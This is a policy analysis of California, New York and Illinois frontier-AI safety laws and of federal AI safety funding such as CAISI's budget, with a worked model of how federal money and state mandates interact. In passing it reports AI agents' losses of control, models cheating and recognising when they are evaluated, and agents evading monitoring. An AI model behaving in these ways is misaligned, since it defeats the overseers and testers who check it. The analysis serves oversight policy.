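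Even with subpoenas, the state has had trouble getting details. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering them with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Companies may also be unable to report some incidents because their own monitoring missed them. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR and similar groups have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing.

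### Who enforces the laws

California has divided the work between existing agencies. The Office of Emergency Services, which mainly prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, receives incident reports. It knows how to pass on an urgent warning, but judging whether an AI agent's deception reveals a higher catastrophic risk takes different expertise. Attorney General Bonta enforces the law, and his complaint against OpenAI lists eight other state lawyers. The California Department of Technology recommends updates to the law each year.

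New York is creating a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad. Those powers could let New York move faster than California to close a gap like the one exposed by the Hugging Face attack, because California must pass a new statute to change SB 53's definitions. The quality of New York's rules will depend on whether the office can compete with developers to hire people who understand frontier models.

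While SB 53 was still before the legislature, OpenAI (2025) argued in a letter to Newsom that national bodies such as CAISI could carry out reviews "that a state simply cannot do", including tests that require sensitive information and national security expertise. OpenAI had an obvious interest in lighter state regulation, but a state office probably can't assess on its own whether a model gives meaningful help with a biological weapon. However, a state can check compliance with most of the duties in SB 53 without that expertise, because they involve things like publishing a framework or meeting a deadline.

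Outside audits could supply some of the missing skill, but Ostrom's warning about unqualified certifiers applies to auditors too, and auditors paid by the companies they audit have another reason to be lenient. California's new rules on auditors' independence and integrity address this conflict of interest, but the state's registry isn't due until 2029, which is a long wait when the best models change within months.

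SB 53 also sets up a consortium to design a framework for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for research, according to the California Legislature. The consortium's report is due by January 1, 2027, but its work depends on the legislature appropriating money. If the state eventually builds the cluster, university researchers could use it to study AI safety without relying on a developer for computing power. They would still need access to the most capable models, which SB 53 doesn't give them.

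### The case for state action

Supporters argue that states have to act because Congress hasn't. "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation," Pritzker said when he signed the Illinois law, which follows those of California and New York (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Newsom had made the same case for SB 53, presenting it as a model for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. WilmerHale noted that in September 2026, as California's governor considered a new set of bills, AI executives were in Washington endorsing a federal approach that favours self-regulation.

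The events of 2026 support this argument, though they are better evidence for active state enforcement than for SB 53 itself. If the complaint is accurate, a state investigation led OpenAI to admit to more than 80 losses of control. But the investigation relied on general powers that California's Attorney General had before the state passed any AI safety law.

Brookings defends SB 53 as a first step that begins with structured transparency and gathers evidence for later regulation. The Hugging Face attack can be seen as an example of such evidence. It exposed a gap in the law's definitions within seven months of the law taking effect, and a company that had opposed the law then asked the state to close the gap. But this approach works only if someone sees the evidence. Incident reports are confidential, and the yearly public summaries won't name the companies, so outside researchers may learn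 little from them.

### The patchwork objection

The main objection to state laws is that differing rules impose costs without making anyone safer. President Trump warned of "50 discordant" standards in his December 2025 executive order, which directs federal agencies to challenge some state AI laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, similarly opposed California's audit bills, saying they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

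The problem is smaller for frontier developers than the number of state laws suggests. States have debated thousands of AI bills and enacted hundreds, but most of these laws set up study committees, guide schools or otherwise place no duties on companies that develop or deploy models, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Few are safety laws aimed at the most capable models, and New York amended its law to largely match California's. Morrison Foerster expected the change to make it somewhat easier to comply in several states. New York's new office may also accept federal rules in place of its own for incident reporting.

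Some of the remaining differences are easy to handle. A company facing a 72-hour deadline in New York and a 15-day deadline in California can send both reports within 72 hours. It then has less time to investigate and must check two definitions of an incident, but it doesn't have to build two versions of its model.

Audit requirements are harder to reconcile than disclosure duties. If Illinois and California recognise different auditors or standards, a developer may have to pay for two examinations of the same safety practices, and the second may reveal little new. New York's department could also write rules that make the RAISE Act diverge from SB 53 again. The patchwork objection is therefore weak against the disclosure duties now in force but stronger against the audit requirements that states are adding. A shared auditing standard would answer much of the objection if states accepted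 one another's results.

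## What federal money for AI safety pays for

Congress gave CAISI, the federal body that tests frontier AI models, up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. By July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to using AI in scientific research. Only the CAISI money has much to do with safety, so any comparison with the smart-meter grants depends on what counts as safety spending.

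One reasonable definition of safety spending is money meant mainly to find or reduce dangers from AI models, such as help with making weapons, security weaknesses or loss of human control. This excludes spending on more capable AI, on AI for other sciences or on computing for researchers in general, even if some of it also helps safety.

NIST, which houses CAISI, spends its AI budget on both safety and other work. Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement science in 2026, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. NIST also measures how well AI performs at ordinary tasks, so *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026) overstates safety funding by counting the whole sum. But counting only CAISI's $10 million probably understates it, because better ways of measuring AI can improve safety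 tests too.

### What CAISI's budget buys

CAISI had about $15 million to spend in 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

The administration wants to more than double CAISI's regular budget for 2027. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* adds $16 million to a base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives a total of $28 million, apparently because it includes an adjustment for inflation. Congress has not passed the 2027 spending bills. A stopgap law keeps agencies open until December 11, and *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) says Congress will most likely pass another stopgap that holds spending at existing levels into early 2027.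 CAISI would then have to wait for any increase.

Most of the extra $16 million would stay within the federal government or go to its suppliers. About $5.1 million would cover pay and benefits for 34 new posts, including AI evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive cybersecurity. Another $3 million would pay for research contracts, $1.8 million for equipment, and only $0.8 million for grants.

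NIST expects to publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 with the increase and four without it. By 2029, the numbers would be twelve and five. If the whole increase is counted toward these reports, each additional one would cost about $4 million in 2027 and $2.3 million by 2029. This overstates the cost of a report because $11 million of the increase is for rapid testing, and some of those results might never become public.

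Some of this work is only loosely connected to safety. The request also includes plans to speed up the adoption of American AI abroad and to promote models that protect "free speech and American values". CAISI's studies of propaganda and censorship in Chinese models may be useful, but they wouldn't help a state assess whether a developer can keep control of its AI agents.

### Voluntary agreements and unpublished results

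CAISI tests AI developers' models under voluntary agreements and gives the developers feedback. No law requires developers to take part or to fix the problems CAISI finds. In September 2026, President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a new voluntary pact, but the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

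It has become harder even to confirm that these agreements exist. In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website describing CAISI's agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation.

A month later the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, although it had asked Congress for $5 million to research and publish them. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials asking them to reverse the decision (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In his letter, he noted that CAISI had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones and exposed security vulnerabilities.

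Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report explaining how to defeat a model's safeguards could help attackers. But a state or an auditor could learn that the safeguards had failed from a summary that left out the method. One finding of this kind did become public after the halt. In July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, quotes their finding that its safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development".

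### A chemistry test from agreement to result

The clearest example of how CAISI's work reaches the public is DualChem, a test of how much AI models help people with chemistry that could serve good or harmful ends. The company Scale AI published it in October 2026, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how it came about. (CAISSI is CAISI's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.)

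Scale and the government announced a research agreement in February 2025. Under this type of agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but can't pay its partner, so federal money covered only CAISI's share of the work. Scale asked which national security risks to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

Experts put together DualChem's 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. The questions are realistic but ambiguous in purpose, such as how to carry out a process that could make either a useful material or a dangerous one. Earlier tests had mostly used openly harmful requests. Scale kept the data private so that developers couldn't train their models on the answers.

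Scale then ran the test on about 30 frontier models. They answered roughly 50% of the questions accurately, and the best reached about 67%. Their judgments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. The researchers found no pattern of models refusing more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, though they had expected one.

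The results reveal a weakness in the models' safeguards, but they don't show that a novice could make a chemical weapon. Making one would also require materials, equipment and practical skill, which a set of questions can't measure. The work took 20 months, long enough for developers to replace many of their models.

A state agency or outside auditor can use the overall findings, but would presumably need help from Scale or CAISI to test another model, because the test questions are secret. Scale has a commercial interest in more of this work and told FedScoop that it could build similar tests in any field the government wanted. Meta, an AI developer, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025.

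### Standards, university research and AI for science

Standards are easier to share than secret tests. In February 2026 CAISI began an initiative on the security, identity and interoperability of AI agents, according to Almeida. If it produces a good standard for recording what an agent does, for example, an auditor in Illinois could use that standard to check a developer's practices without any secret data.

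NIST also has a separate platform for grading AI models on data that NIST keeps private (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Its first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). Money for the platform is mostly general AI spending, because the platform measures how well models perform in these fields.

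The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds research proposals from scientists, engineers and educators, and NSF's *Super Intelligence* calls it a major federal funder of AI research. Safety is a small part of the AI research it funds. In 2023, for example, NSF began funding university research on the safety of systems that learn from data. States and auditors can use the published research, but a new method described in a paper needs much more work before an auditor can run it as a test.

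In September 2026 NSF announced a centre to give more researchers access to computing power (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*). It is meant to help them develop AI, so it counts as general spending, although safety researchers may benefit too. The administration wants to cut funding for the group of science agencies that includes NSF and NASA by 31.3% in fiscal year 2027, to $22.8 billion (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*).

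The largest sum goes to the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy leads to speed up scientific research with AI. By July, agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it across 278 projects, according to Stan's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026). That averages about $18 million per project, more than CAISI had for the whole year. By October, the number of projects had grown to 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

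Defence research is more closely related to safety. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme to protect machine-learning systems from inputs designed to deceive them. The programme paid companies and universities and publicly released some of its testing tools, which auditors can use. But those tools test whether an attacker can fool a system, and state laws on frontier AI address other risks too.

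| Programme | Who receives the money | What it produces | Can a state or auditor use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Mostly federal staff and contractors | Model tests, feedback to developers, standards | Standards and published findings only |
| NIST's other AI work | Mainly NIST's own laboratories | Measurement methods and performance tests | Yes, where published |
| NSF | Mostly university researchers | Research papers and access to computing | Papers, but few are ready-made tests |
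| Genesis Mission | Research projects that use AI | Scientific results | Rarely, for judging safety |
| DARPA's 2019 programme | Companies and universities | Defences and testing tools | Yes, for one kind of attack |

### No counterpart to the smart-meter grants

None of these programmes pays states to oversee frontier AI or developers to meet safety duties. AI has no equivalent of the Recovery Act arrangement, in which a utility could combine a federal grant with its state's permission to charge customers.

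States do receive federal money for related purposes. In September 2026, NIST (2026) awarded more than $1.7 million for cybersecurity training projects across eight states. These projects might eventually train people a state AI office could hire, but they don't pay for oversight. Federal broadband funding is far larger, but it matters here mainly because it gives the federal government leverage over state AI laws, which a later section covers.

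The Recovery Act also funded regulators, giving state utility commissions $44 million, about four times what Congress gave CAISI in 2026. The federal government has given nothing comparable to the state offices that enforce AI safety laws.

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion committed by July 2026 |
| Recovery Act money for the grid | $4.5 billion, once |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80–90 million a year |
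| NIST's AI work, including CAISI's $10 million | $56 million in 2026 |
| Recovery Act money for state commissions | $44 million, once |
| CAISI, including its loan | About $15 million in 2026 |

The British budget figure is an estimate from two comparisons with CAISI. ABC News puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, which implies about $80 million. Transformer says the UK institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, which implies just under $90 million if Transformer counted the loan as part of CAISI's funding. The UK institute also has more than three times CAISI's staff.

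The $4.5 billion for the grid, spread over the six years of the smart-meter projects, comes to $750 million a year, or 50 times CAISI's 2026 budget, before adjusting for inflation. AI safety doesn't necessarily need as much money, since a testing body employs specialists and rents computers rather than putting equipment in millions of homes. The share of the cost that the government covered is a more useful comparison. Recovery Act grants paid about 43% of the cost of the projects they supported ($3.4 billion of $8 billion), enough to change whether a utility went ahead.

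CAISI's $10 million budget is tiny compared with what developers spend. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) describes a surge in AI capital spending that some observers rank among the largest technology-driven investments. Developers don't generally publish comparable figures for safety, so the federal share of safety spending is unknown. But a company that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53 takes in 50 times CAISI's budget. The largest developers take in much more, so giving them that entire budget would hardly change what they could afford to test.

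### The case for more federal money

The economic argument is that a good safety test is a public good, since other developers, states and auditors can use the method at little extra cost. As with renewable energy research, a company that pays for the work shares the benefit with its competitors, so it will probably do too little. DualChem suggests one limit, because a test stops working if developers can train on the questions. The method and results can be public, but someone trustworthy has to keep the questions secret and run the test.

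Governments also know things that companies don't. Scale had experience building tests, but the government knew more about the national security risks and could bring the right experts together.

Britain's experience is some evidence that a larger budget produces more results. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published safety information for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported problems privately, which this count would miss. The UK institute also has closer links to the rest of its government, which could explain part of the difference.

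House members (2026) who asked appropriators for more money emphasised keeping America's lead in AI. This argument may win votes, but if Congress funds a safety body like CAISI to help American companies compete, its staff may hesitate to publish bad news about American models.

OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. It has a stake in the outcome because it prefers national to state review, but it may still be right about the budget.

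### The case against

One objection is that taxpayers shouldn't subsidise rich developers, who could easily afford to buy the expert feedback they get from CAISI. The objection is much stronger against paying for a company's routine tests than against paying to develop methods that everyone can use. Congress could charge developers for testing their models, but CAISI would then have the same conflict of interest as auditors whom the companies pay.

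CAISI already has reasons to avoid offending developers. It needs their permission to test their models before release, and it recruits from the same small group of experts as they do. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI. Such experience is valuable and rare, but it increases the risk that officials will come to see the companies' interests as their own. The salaries in NIST's request, about $144,000 to $169,000 for most of the new technical posts, won't make it easy to keep experts whom developers also want to hire. A larger budget would help with salaries, but CAISI would still depend on the companies for access to their models.

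Political control is a more serious problem, because more money could make it worse. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. Transformer reported that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October, the administration was reportedly planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026, citing The Information).

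Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the industry. Others expected that closer contact with the president would bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. More influence would be welcome, since CAISI's test results seem to have had little effect on the administration's decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, even though CAISI had apparently tested the model only days earlier. The White House itself is less likely to provide money, because its science office, which now helps to manage CAISI, has a total budget of only $8 million, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

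An administration with close control over a testing body could also treat companies unfairly, suppressing a bad result for a developer it liked and publicising one for a developer it disliked. Congress could reduce this risk by giving CAISI a legal duty to publish test results, with narrow exceptions for dangerous details. Without that duty, a larger budget might pay for many more tests that no state or auditor ever sees.

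There is also a practical limit on how fast the budget can grow. In 2025 NIST committed only $38.2 million of the $51 million Congress had given it for AI, and it had 81 AI posts but the equivalent of 67 full-time staff. The uncommitted money carried over to the next year, but if CAISI is short of people as well as money, doubling its budget won't quickly double the number of tests.

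## Whether federal money would strengthen state AI laws

Federal money would probably strengthen state AI laws most by paying for things the laws depend on but don't supply, such as qualified testers and reliable test methods. It would add little if it went to large developers, who can already afford to comply. Nobody has measured how federal funding and state mandates interact for AI, so these judgments rest on how the policies work and on recent research into who can test frontier models.

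### Utilities and AI developers

Gao and Zhang had data on 2,798 utilities, but far fewer companies train frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, lists seven companies with their own safety policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a study of seven developers, one company's unusual decision could account for the whole result, while it would barely change an average across thousands of utilities.

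Utilities and AI developers differ even more in how they pay for projects. State commissions could block a utility's project by refusing cost recovery, which made a positive interaction between federal money and state mandates almost automatic. A frontier developer raises private capital and needs no state's permission to spend it on safety. It could use a federal grant in a state with no AI law, and it can obey an AI law without a grant, so if money and mandates are complementary in AI, it must be for some other reason.

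Smart meter technology also changed slowly enough that a grant could buy equipment that stayed useful for years. Maine's commission spread the cost of Central Maine Power's meters over 22 years. A test of an AI model, however, covers only the version tested. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should reassess a language model whenever its developer deploys an updated version. A one-off grant for AI testing would therefore pay for results that soon go out of date, although good methods and trained people would stay useful longer.

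Finally, smart meters are easy to count, but the number of AI tests is a much poorer guide to safety, because evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want remain "notoriously difficult" to build, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluator METR, also says that models cheat more than they used to and are learning to recognise when someone is evaluating them, as reported in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

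### One state's law across the country

California's AI law, SB 53, has much more effect outside the state than its utility commission's order on smart meters did. Brookings argues that SB 53 effectively sets a national standard, because most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to keep different safety practices elsewhere. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* compares this to the "California effect" of the state's rules on car emissions and consumer privacy. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

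With SB 53 in force, almost every large American developer is covered by a transparency law, so Y(neither) and Y(money only) describe conditions that no longer exist for disclosure. A federal agency setting its budget mainly needs to know Y(both) − Y(mandate only), which is the effect of adding money to the existing laws. The full interaction formula becomes important again if Congress considers removing the state laws, because federal money would then operate without a state mandate.

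National reach also means that the agency would gain little by steering money towards states with AI laws. A smart-meter grant to a utility in Maine paid for meters in Maine, but a better test of a frontier model is equally useful in a state with no AI law. A second state's near-copy of SB 53 adds little to that test's force. A law that creates a new kind of duty can still make a difference. Illinois's audits, for example, will examine a developer's practices as a whole, and the developer must publish a redacted report that customers and officials in any state can read.

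### Five uses of federal money

The likely interaction depends on what the money buys:

| Federal money for | Money alone | State law alone | Both | Likely interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' compliance costs | Some extra testing, mostly at small developers | Large developers comply at their own expense | About the same compliance, partly at taxpayers' expense | Zero or negative |
| Test methods | Developers can use them or ignore them | Companies and auditors choose their own methods | Auditors can apply a common method | Positive if the methods are sound |
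| Outside testers | More capacity, but only willing developers use it | Demand for tests may exceed capacity | More of the required tests take place | Positive while testers are scarce |
| Technical staff for state offices | Staff with no AI law to administer | Reports that the office may be unable to assess | Better review of reports | Positive, but near zero where fees already pay for staff |
| Shared incident data | A few voluntary reports | Confidential reports held by separate state offices | Wider analysis, if the states share reports | Weakly positive |

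#### Grants to developers

Giving developers money to comply most closely resembles the Recovery Act grants, but it is the least promising option. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Suppose a yearly audit costs $5 million (an invented figure), or about 1% of the smallest covered company's revenue. The company has to buy the audit with or without help, so a federal grant of $2.5 million would reduce its costs without producing another audit. Similarly, a tax credit under a strict renewable quota makes compliance cheaper without adding wind farms.

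Low penalties could create an exception, as they can in renewable energy. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). A company that cared only about the fine might skip a $5 million audit, and a grant of more than $4 million would bring the audit's cost below the maximum first fine. But few large developers would probably decide based on the fine alone, because openly breaking the law would also risk losing customers' trust and facing further lawsuits.

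Grants could change more at small developers below the revenue threshold. Some of these developers might use a grant to pay for an outside test they couldn't otherwise afford. But the state duty wouldn't apply to them, so the combined effect of the two policies would just be the sum of their separate effects.

#### Test methods

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that SB 53 lets companies work out the details of its requirements as best practices develop. Illinois leaves a similar gap for auditors, who must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). Accountants have such standards, but *Frontier AI Auditing* found no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI. For now, Illinois's auditors will check whether companies meet the standards they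 set for themselves, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Federal research could help fill the gap by making state laws more demanding without any change to their text. Suppose NIST publishes a sound method for testing whether an AI agent tries to evade monitoring. Developers could ignore it if there were no state law, but SB 53 requires large developers to document how their frameworks align with national and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. If the method became a national standard, a company that didn't use it would have to explain its choice or leave a visible omission in its framework. An Illinois auditor could also treat the method as a best practice.

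Federal money and state AI laws would probably make each other more effective, but two things limit this effect. First, money for testing can improve safety even without a legal duty. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers fixed safety problems before release after the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI found them in voluntary tests. Second, private groups are also writing standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, which covers evaluators' independence, their access to models and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. If private standards become good enough for auditors to rely on, federal ones will add less.

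A federal method also has to measure what it is supposed to measure. Kalkar and colleagues recommend separating the criteria that evaluators can already verify from those that still lack a reliable method, and adding legal duties as the methods mature. Federal money could pay for validating these methods, which a single developer has little reason to fund.

#### State staff and incident reports

Federal money to hire AI specialists would achieve little if a state office had no AI law to administer. Where there is a law, specialists could make the reports it requires far more useful. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services quarterly summaries of their internal assessments of catastrophic risk. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, which generally prefers light regulation, warns that these summaries could become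 "bureaucratic sludge" unless the office analyses them and shares what it learns. Two or three specialists who can tell a weak assessment from a strong one might prevent that.

The case for federal money is weaker in New York and Illinois. New York's new office will charge developers fees to pay for oversight, according to Fisher Phillips. Levi and colleagues report that Illinois can divide the cost of administering its act among large developers. Federal grants for the same positions would mostly replace those fees. Lending federal experts to the states could help more than cash if government salaries are too low to attract specialists.

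Combining incident reports from California, New York and Illinois would mostly produce duplicates, because the same few companies operate nationwide. An incident serious enough to report in California will often have to be reported in the other two states as well. A federal programme would add more by analysing the reports and passing the lessons on to testers, who can't normally see the reports. The analysis could reveal patterns across several developers that each of them may miss on its own. *Frontier AI Auditing* says near-misses in aviation often give early warning of later failures, which offers some support for analysing AI incidents in this way.

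Federal reporting could also replace state reporting. California may designate federal rules as an alternative only if they are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" its own, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. New York's office can accept federal rules too, according to Davis Polk. A developer would then file one report instead of several, but a federal system that collected the same information would not make the state laws more effective.

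### Testers, time and access

The shortage that most limits what a state law can achieve is probably that of qualified outside evaluators. *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, warned that the supply of capable evaluators lagged behind the pace of AI innovation. The gap remains, and Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool as small and overlapping heavily with developers' own staff and contractors. The criteria and institutions needed to certify evaluators don't yet exist. Most expertise in frontier AI safety is still inside the companies that build the models, according to Fortune (2026).

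Testers are also short of time and computing power. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Tests of hacking skills are especially expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client wanted a harder version of a popular test, using serious software flaws that nobody had made public. The details of one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

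Money could ease some of these shortages, but it can't make developers give evaluators access. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes limits on the technical information that testers receive, and warns that wider access could strain developers' staff. Researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a legal safe harbour for independent testing, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recounts.

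A useful test needs a competent tester and enough access to the model. Federal money can fund the tester, and a state law can require the access. This is a stronger reason to expect the two to complement each other than the smart-meter comparison is. A law that requires a test without specifying access may produce only a superficial test.

#### Ten releases and four tests

Suppose a state requires an outside test before every major model release, and developers make ten such releases a year. Qualified testers can handle four, and federal money would raise that to nine. Without the requirement, developers would invite tests of three. These numbers are invented, and no state has such a law. Illinois's audits will be yearly and will check a company's compliance rather than each release.

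The number of releases tested is the smaller of two figures, the number that developers submit and the number that testers can handle:

| | Capacity of 4, without federal money | Capacity of 9, with federal money |
|---|---|---|
| No duty, 3 releases submitted | 3 | 3 |
| Testing duty, 10 releases submitted | 4 | 9 |

Money alone changes nothing because testers already have time for every release that developers offer them. The duty alone adds one test. The two together add six, so

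I = 9 − 3 − 4 + 3 = 5

Much of this result depends on the three voluntary tests and on what happens to capacity when the law takes effect:

| Assumption | Neither | Money only | Duty only | Both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers volunteer 3 releases | 3 | 3 | 4 | 9 | +5 |
| Developers volunteer 8 releases | 4 | 8 | 4 | 9 | +1 |
| Testers can already handle 10 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Developers volunteer 6, and fees paid under the duty raise capacity to 9 without federal money | 4 | 6 | 9 | 9 | −2 |

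If developers already want more tests than they can get, federal money works well without a law. In the last row, the duty creates a market that attracts enough testers by itself, and federal money only replaces the developers' fees. The other rows assume that the duty doesn't affect capacity, so the interaction can't be negative, since every test needs both a release and a free tester. The example shows how large the effect could be under different conditions, but the effect is positive partly because of this assumption.

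Voluntary demand may be rising. Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving independent evaluators "employee-like" privileges inside their companies. If other developers follow and actually provide that access, the second row will become more realistic than the first. But Kalkar and colleagues also describe tensions over what these evaluators may publish, and a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment.

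Fees could increase the supply of testers, as in the last row, but probably not immediately. Illinois's audit requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028. When the bill passed, MultiState noted that this gave the field roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. An organisation has to train people before it can earn fees from their audits, so early federal money could help build capacity sooner. The interaction might then be positive for a few years and fade as fees replaced federal money.

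The cost seems manageable. Based on NIST's budget request, each additional CAISI evaluation would cost $2.3 million to $4 million. At that rate, five more tests a year would cost about $12 million to $20 million, roughly as much as CAISI's 2026 budget. The actual cost could differ a lot, because a test in this example might be narrower or deeper than a CAISI evaluation.

A developer that can't find a qualified tester might delay its release or break the law, but it would more likely hire someone less qualified. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that asking for more audits than the field can supply encourages corner-cutting, and advises policymakers to monitor capacity when they introduce requirements. In the example, the duty alone might then produce ten official tests, six of them poor. If federal money made five of those six good, a count of completed tests would not show the improvement.

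Pre-release tests can also come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal evaluation. Federal money for testing earlier in development would address this danger, but the duty in the example would give developers no reason to use that money.

#### A disclosure duty

Where a state requires developers to publish a safety framework, federal money has no comparable shortage to relieve. If six of seven large developers would publish one without a mandate, federal money alone would leave the number at six. A state law would raise it to seven with or without federal money, so I is zero.

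SB 53 and the RAISE Act overlap heavily with what companies were already doing. *Frontier AI Auditing* compared companies' policies with the risks these laws cover, and judged that both the policies and the laws fully covered information security and partly covered deliberate misuse and unintended model behaviour. Disclosure laws are still valuable because they make voluntary promises enforceable, but they don't need a grant to do that. Federal money would matter only if it paid someone to check what the companies had published.

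### How the combination could fail

#### Replacing private money

Developers already pay for some outside testing, and federal money could let them stop. In the first version of the example, suppose that once federal money is available, developers cut three tests they would have funded under the duty. The two policies then produce six tests instead of nine, and I falls from 5 to 2. If developers cut five, I falls to zero. The size of this effect in AI is unknown, but it is a reasonable worry. Ohio's utility regulators halved what customers would pay for AEP's smart-grid project because federal money was available.

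A matching rule like the one for Recovery Act grants would limit the loss by requiring developers to put their own money into each project. Congress could also avoid most of the problem by funding methods, training and replication, which individual developers have less reason to pay for.

#### Passing the checklist

A state law that referred to a federal test would also give developers a stronger reason to optimise for it. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that when every model scores 95% on a test, companies may be training on it. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluators could reduce a lucrative business to streamlined checklists that lack scientific rigour. Grants paid per completed test would make this worse, because evaluators would earn more by testing faster.

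*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests learning from companies that test computer security by attacking systems, looking for unexpected weaknesses and combining small ones. A state could require this sort of open-ended testing, and federal money could help pay for the time it takes. Regulators would find it harder to compare companies this way than with a standard test, but a standard test gives them little information once developers have learned to pass it.

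#### Auditors who depend on developers

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another, and the ratings stopped reflecting the risk. Kalkar and colleagues fear the same result if AI developers can choose and pay their own auditors. Many organisations that assess AI are small, which makes them vulnerable to becoming dependent on the developers who pay them, according to Tech Policy Press.

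Illinois bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. The ban presumably doesn't cover the audit fee, since the developer hires the auditor. There are so few frontier developers that it is hard for an auditor to avoid depending on each client. Accounting rules often treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for seven frontier developers and charged them equally would get about 14% of its fees from each.

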